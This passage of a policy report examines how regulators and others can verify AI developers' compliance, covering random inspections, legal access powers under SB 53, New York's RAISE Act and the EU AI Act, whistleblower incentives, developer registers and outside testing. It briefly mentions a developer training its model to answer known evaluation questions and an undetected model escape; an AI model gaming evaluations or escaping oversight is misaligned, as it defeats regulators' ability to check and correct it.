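In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4% and their injury costs by 26%. They found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or companies' chances of survival.

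The estimate for injuries is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%. The design was also weaker than the study's title suggests. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn its random sample, so they had to find comparison companies themselves, matching them by industry and region. The review therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate.

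The same researchers later studied a federal programme that chose among the most hazardous workplaces by lottery, which gave them a randomised comparison. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the results for 13,251 workplaces. Over four years, an inspection prevented about 4% of the injuries that kept people off work, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection cost the government about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, preventing one such injury cost about $4,250.

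Together these studies make it likely that inspections help, though perhaps by less than the first one suggested. Random inspections, unlike complaints, can also be used to estimate how many companies break the rules, but inspectors need a list of companies to choose from. If they visit 100 companies chosen at random from the list and find violations at 30, the rate among all the companies on the list is probably between 21% and 39%.

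An inspector at an AI company could compare the safety plan with dated test records, check who can copy the model's weights, and see whether anybody responded to the monitoring system's alerts. These checks would expose many companies that don't follow their safety plans. But the company produces these records, and while a factory inspector can see that a saw has no guard, an inspector at an AI company may not notice that some records are missing.

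### Who has the power to look

SB 53 gives nobody an express right to enter a developer's premises, test its models or demand unpublished documents. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, described in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, required developers to show state officials their unredacted safety protocols and hire an independent auditor every year. The final act omits the audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the amended text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must keep unredacted documents for five years but has no express duty to hand them over. But the state's new AI office can add reporting requirements through regulations.

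Attorneys general can also use their general powers to demand a company's documents. In June 2026 a group of them subpoenaed OpenAI's internal documents on matters such as user data and the safety of minors, as The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* reports. A subpoena could presumably also obtain an unredacted safety plan, but it can't obtain the results of a test that the company never ran.

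The EU's authorities have much stronger powers. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 74* gives national authorities full access to documentation and to providers' training and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Article 74 also applies the EU's general rules on product inspections to AI. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which contains those rules, lets officials open investigations on their own initiative, arrive unannounced and enter business premises.

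*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents about general-purpose models. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The AI Office can't surprise the developer, because a request for access has to state its purpose and set a deadline.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do. This protects the evaluation, because a developer that could read the evaluators' questions could train its model to answer them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had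 with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

| Power | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU national authorities, high-risk systems | EU AI Office, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand unpublished documents | Not in the act | Possibly, through new regulations | Yes | Yes |
| Test the system or model | Not in the act | Not in the act | Yes | Yes |
| Arrive unannounced | Not in the act | Not in the act | Yes | Not under Article 92 |
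| See source code | Not in the act | Not in the act | As a last resort | Yes, if the evaluation requires it |

The Commission's only known steps against developers so far are requests for information, so nobody has seen how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights.

Developers can fairly object that weights become easier to steal as more people get access to them. The EU's rules require outside experts to have security protocols, and evaluators could work on the developer's own machines instead of taking a copy. Some risk remains, but a developer that gives hundreds of employees access to a model can't easily argue that five government evaluators are too many.

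### Employees who report their employer

Employees may know things that cloud providers and customers can't, such as that a safety test never took place. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law. If an employee sues and shows that reporting this contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed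 them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

Luskin criticises SB 53's definition of a covered employee for leaving out contractors, outside auditors and most of a company's staff, and considers the standard of catastrophic risk too high. Luskin also objects that the law doesn't spell out compensation such as back pay. The first two criticisms apply mainly to reports of dangers that break no law. A safety employee who reports that the company is ignoring its own framework is reporting a violation, and doesn't have to show a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also preserves an older California law that protects other employees who report violations. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports an alarming but legal experiment may have little protection, and a contractor may have even less.

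On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that workers can report anonymously and that the request named no company. The request came more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, but Mondaq lists laws that James can already use, including New York's data security law and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

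The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, as MultiState points out. New York's general labour law fills much of the gap by protecting employees, former employees and some contractors who report violations or a substantial danger to public safety.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees are an important source of information about companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator. The study includes only exposed frauds, so it can't show how often employees stayed silent.

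Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where companies often defraud the government, employees who sue on the government's behalf can receive a share of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits, which is some reassurance for AI companies that worry about false accusations.

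AI workers can already report certain misconduct to the SEC anonymously and may qualify for an award, according to *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide by KKC, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The same percentages would produce much smaller awards under SB 53, where the maximum fine of $1 million per violation would yield $100,000 to $300,000.

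Many employees of AI companies would risk far more than that, because they own shares or options. An employee who thought only about money would report if

w × A > r × E

where w is the chance of receiving an award, A its size, r the chance of losing the job because of the report, and E the equity the employee would lose with it. Suppose w is 30%, r is 20% and E is $2 million. The employee expects to lose $400,000 by reporting, so the award would have to exceed $1.3 million. (These figures are invented, and many whistleblowers act on conscience.) More than four-fifths of the named employees in the fraud study said they had been fired, pushed out or moved to different duties.

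Contracts can give employees even more to lose by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI dropped these terms once they became public and said it had never enforced them. SB 53 now prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but employees may still say nothing if they would have to hire a lawyer to find out what their contract allows.

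Few employees know all the relevant facts. The people who watch the monitoring system may not know what the company promised in its safety framework, and the lawyers who decided that a law doesn't apply may be bound by professional secrecy. Employees also can't report an escape that everyone at the company missed. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees, which will give a first idea of how many come forward.

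### What a public register would change

If New York City had required employers to file their hiring audits in a central register, researchers would not have needed hundreds of hours to find 116 of them, and employers could not have erased old audits by posting new ones. But an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply to it would still have filed nothing, so null compliance would have continued.

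To end it, the city would have to require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses software to score applicants. Employers that use it but claim the law doesn't apply would have to explain why. Officials could check the declarations against vendors' customer lists, and employers that had stayed silent under the current law would have to either answer truthfully or make a false written statement.

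New York State is about to register AI developers instead of auditing them. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Registration is already open, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

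The developers also pay for administering the act, so enforcement depends less on the state's budget. But DIGIT still has to recruit staff. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes the deputy director appointed in September 2026 as DIGIT's first full-time hire.

A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company the duty covers. Embarrassment may be a stronger incentive, because so few companies train frontier models that journalists and rivals would notice if a famous one didn't file. They might not notice an obscure company that doesn't publish its revenue. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises each developer to write a memo on whether the act covers it, recording its computing assumptions and revenue. The act doesn't require this memo, and it still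 leaves developers to decide for themselves whether they are covered.

The 2026 amendments also removed a rule that covered smaller models distilled from frontier models. A company that makes only distilled models therefore doesn't have to register, unless its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

California has no register, but SB 53 requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it. A definition that allowed this would remove much of the uncertainty that researchers faced in New York City.

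Registers are cheap, and a list of names reveals few trade secrets. Attackers could misuse a list of the places where developers store their weights, but a register of developers doesn't need to include those locations.

### Testing from outside

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen needed only cars and measuring equipment. Researchers can likewise test any AI model that the public can use. New York is setting up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, but the RAISE Act gives the centre no right to examine unreleased models. It will need developers' permission for those, as METR does.

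Hiring software is harder to test from outside because applicants never see their scores. Researchers could send employers matching fake applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. Suppose an employer advances 20% of men and 16% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. With 200 applications from each group, the researchers would expect 40 men and 32 women to advance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 from each group, they would expect 200 and 160, which would be fairly convincing evidence of a real difference. But almost all employers would notice 2,000 fake applicants, and the result wouldn't show whether the software or a recruiter caused the difference.

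Researchers who test a website without the company's cooperation may violate its terms of use. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that creating fake job-seeker accounts in breach of such terms would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue over the breach. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. A statute would protect researchers better, because a developer could withdraw its promise.

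Developers object that published attacks on their models help criminals and that they can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker. A workable answer from software security is for researchers to report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before publishing. Protection for researchers could depend on their following that procedure.

Each source still needs something from the company:

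| Source | What it can verify | What it still needs from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers and chip sellers | The most computation a developer could have done with their chips | How it used them, and what other chips it has |
| Customers | Which product they use, and for what | How the company built and tested it |
| Victims | That an attack or other harm happened | Often, whose model caused it and how |
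| Inspectors | Whether records, security and staff accounts match the safety plan | Complete and honest records |
| Government evaluators | What a model can do in their tests | The same version that the company uses or sells |
| Employees | What the company knew, and when | Monitoring good enough for someone to notice a problem |
| Public registers | Which companies accept that the law covers them | A correct decision about whether it does |
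| Outside researchers | How a released product behaves | Permission to test, and access to anything unreleased |
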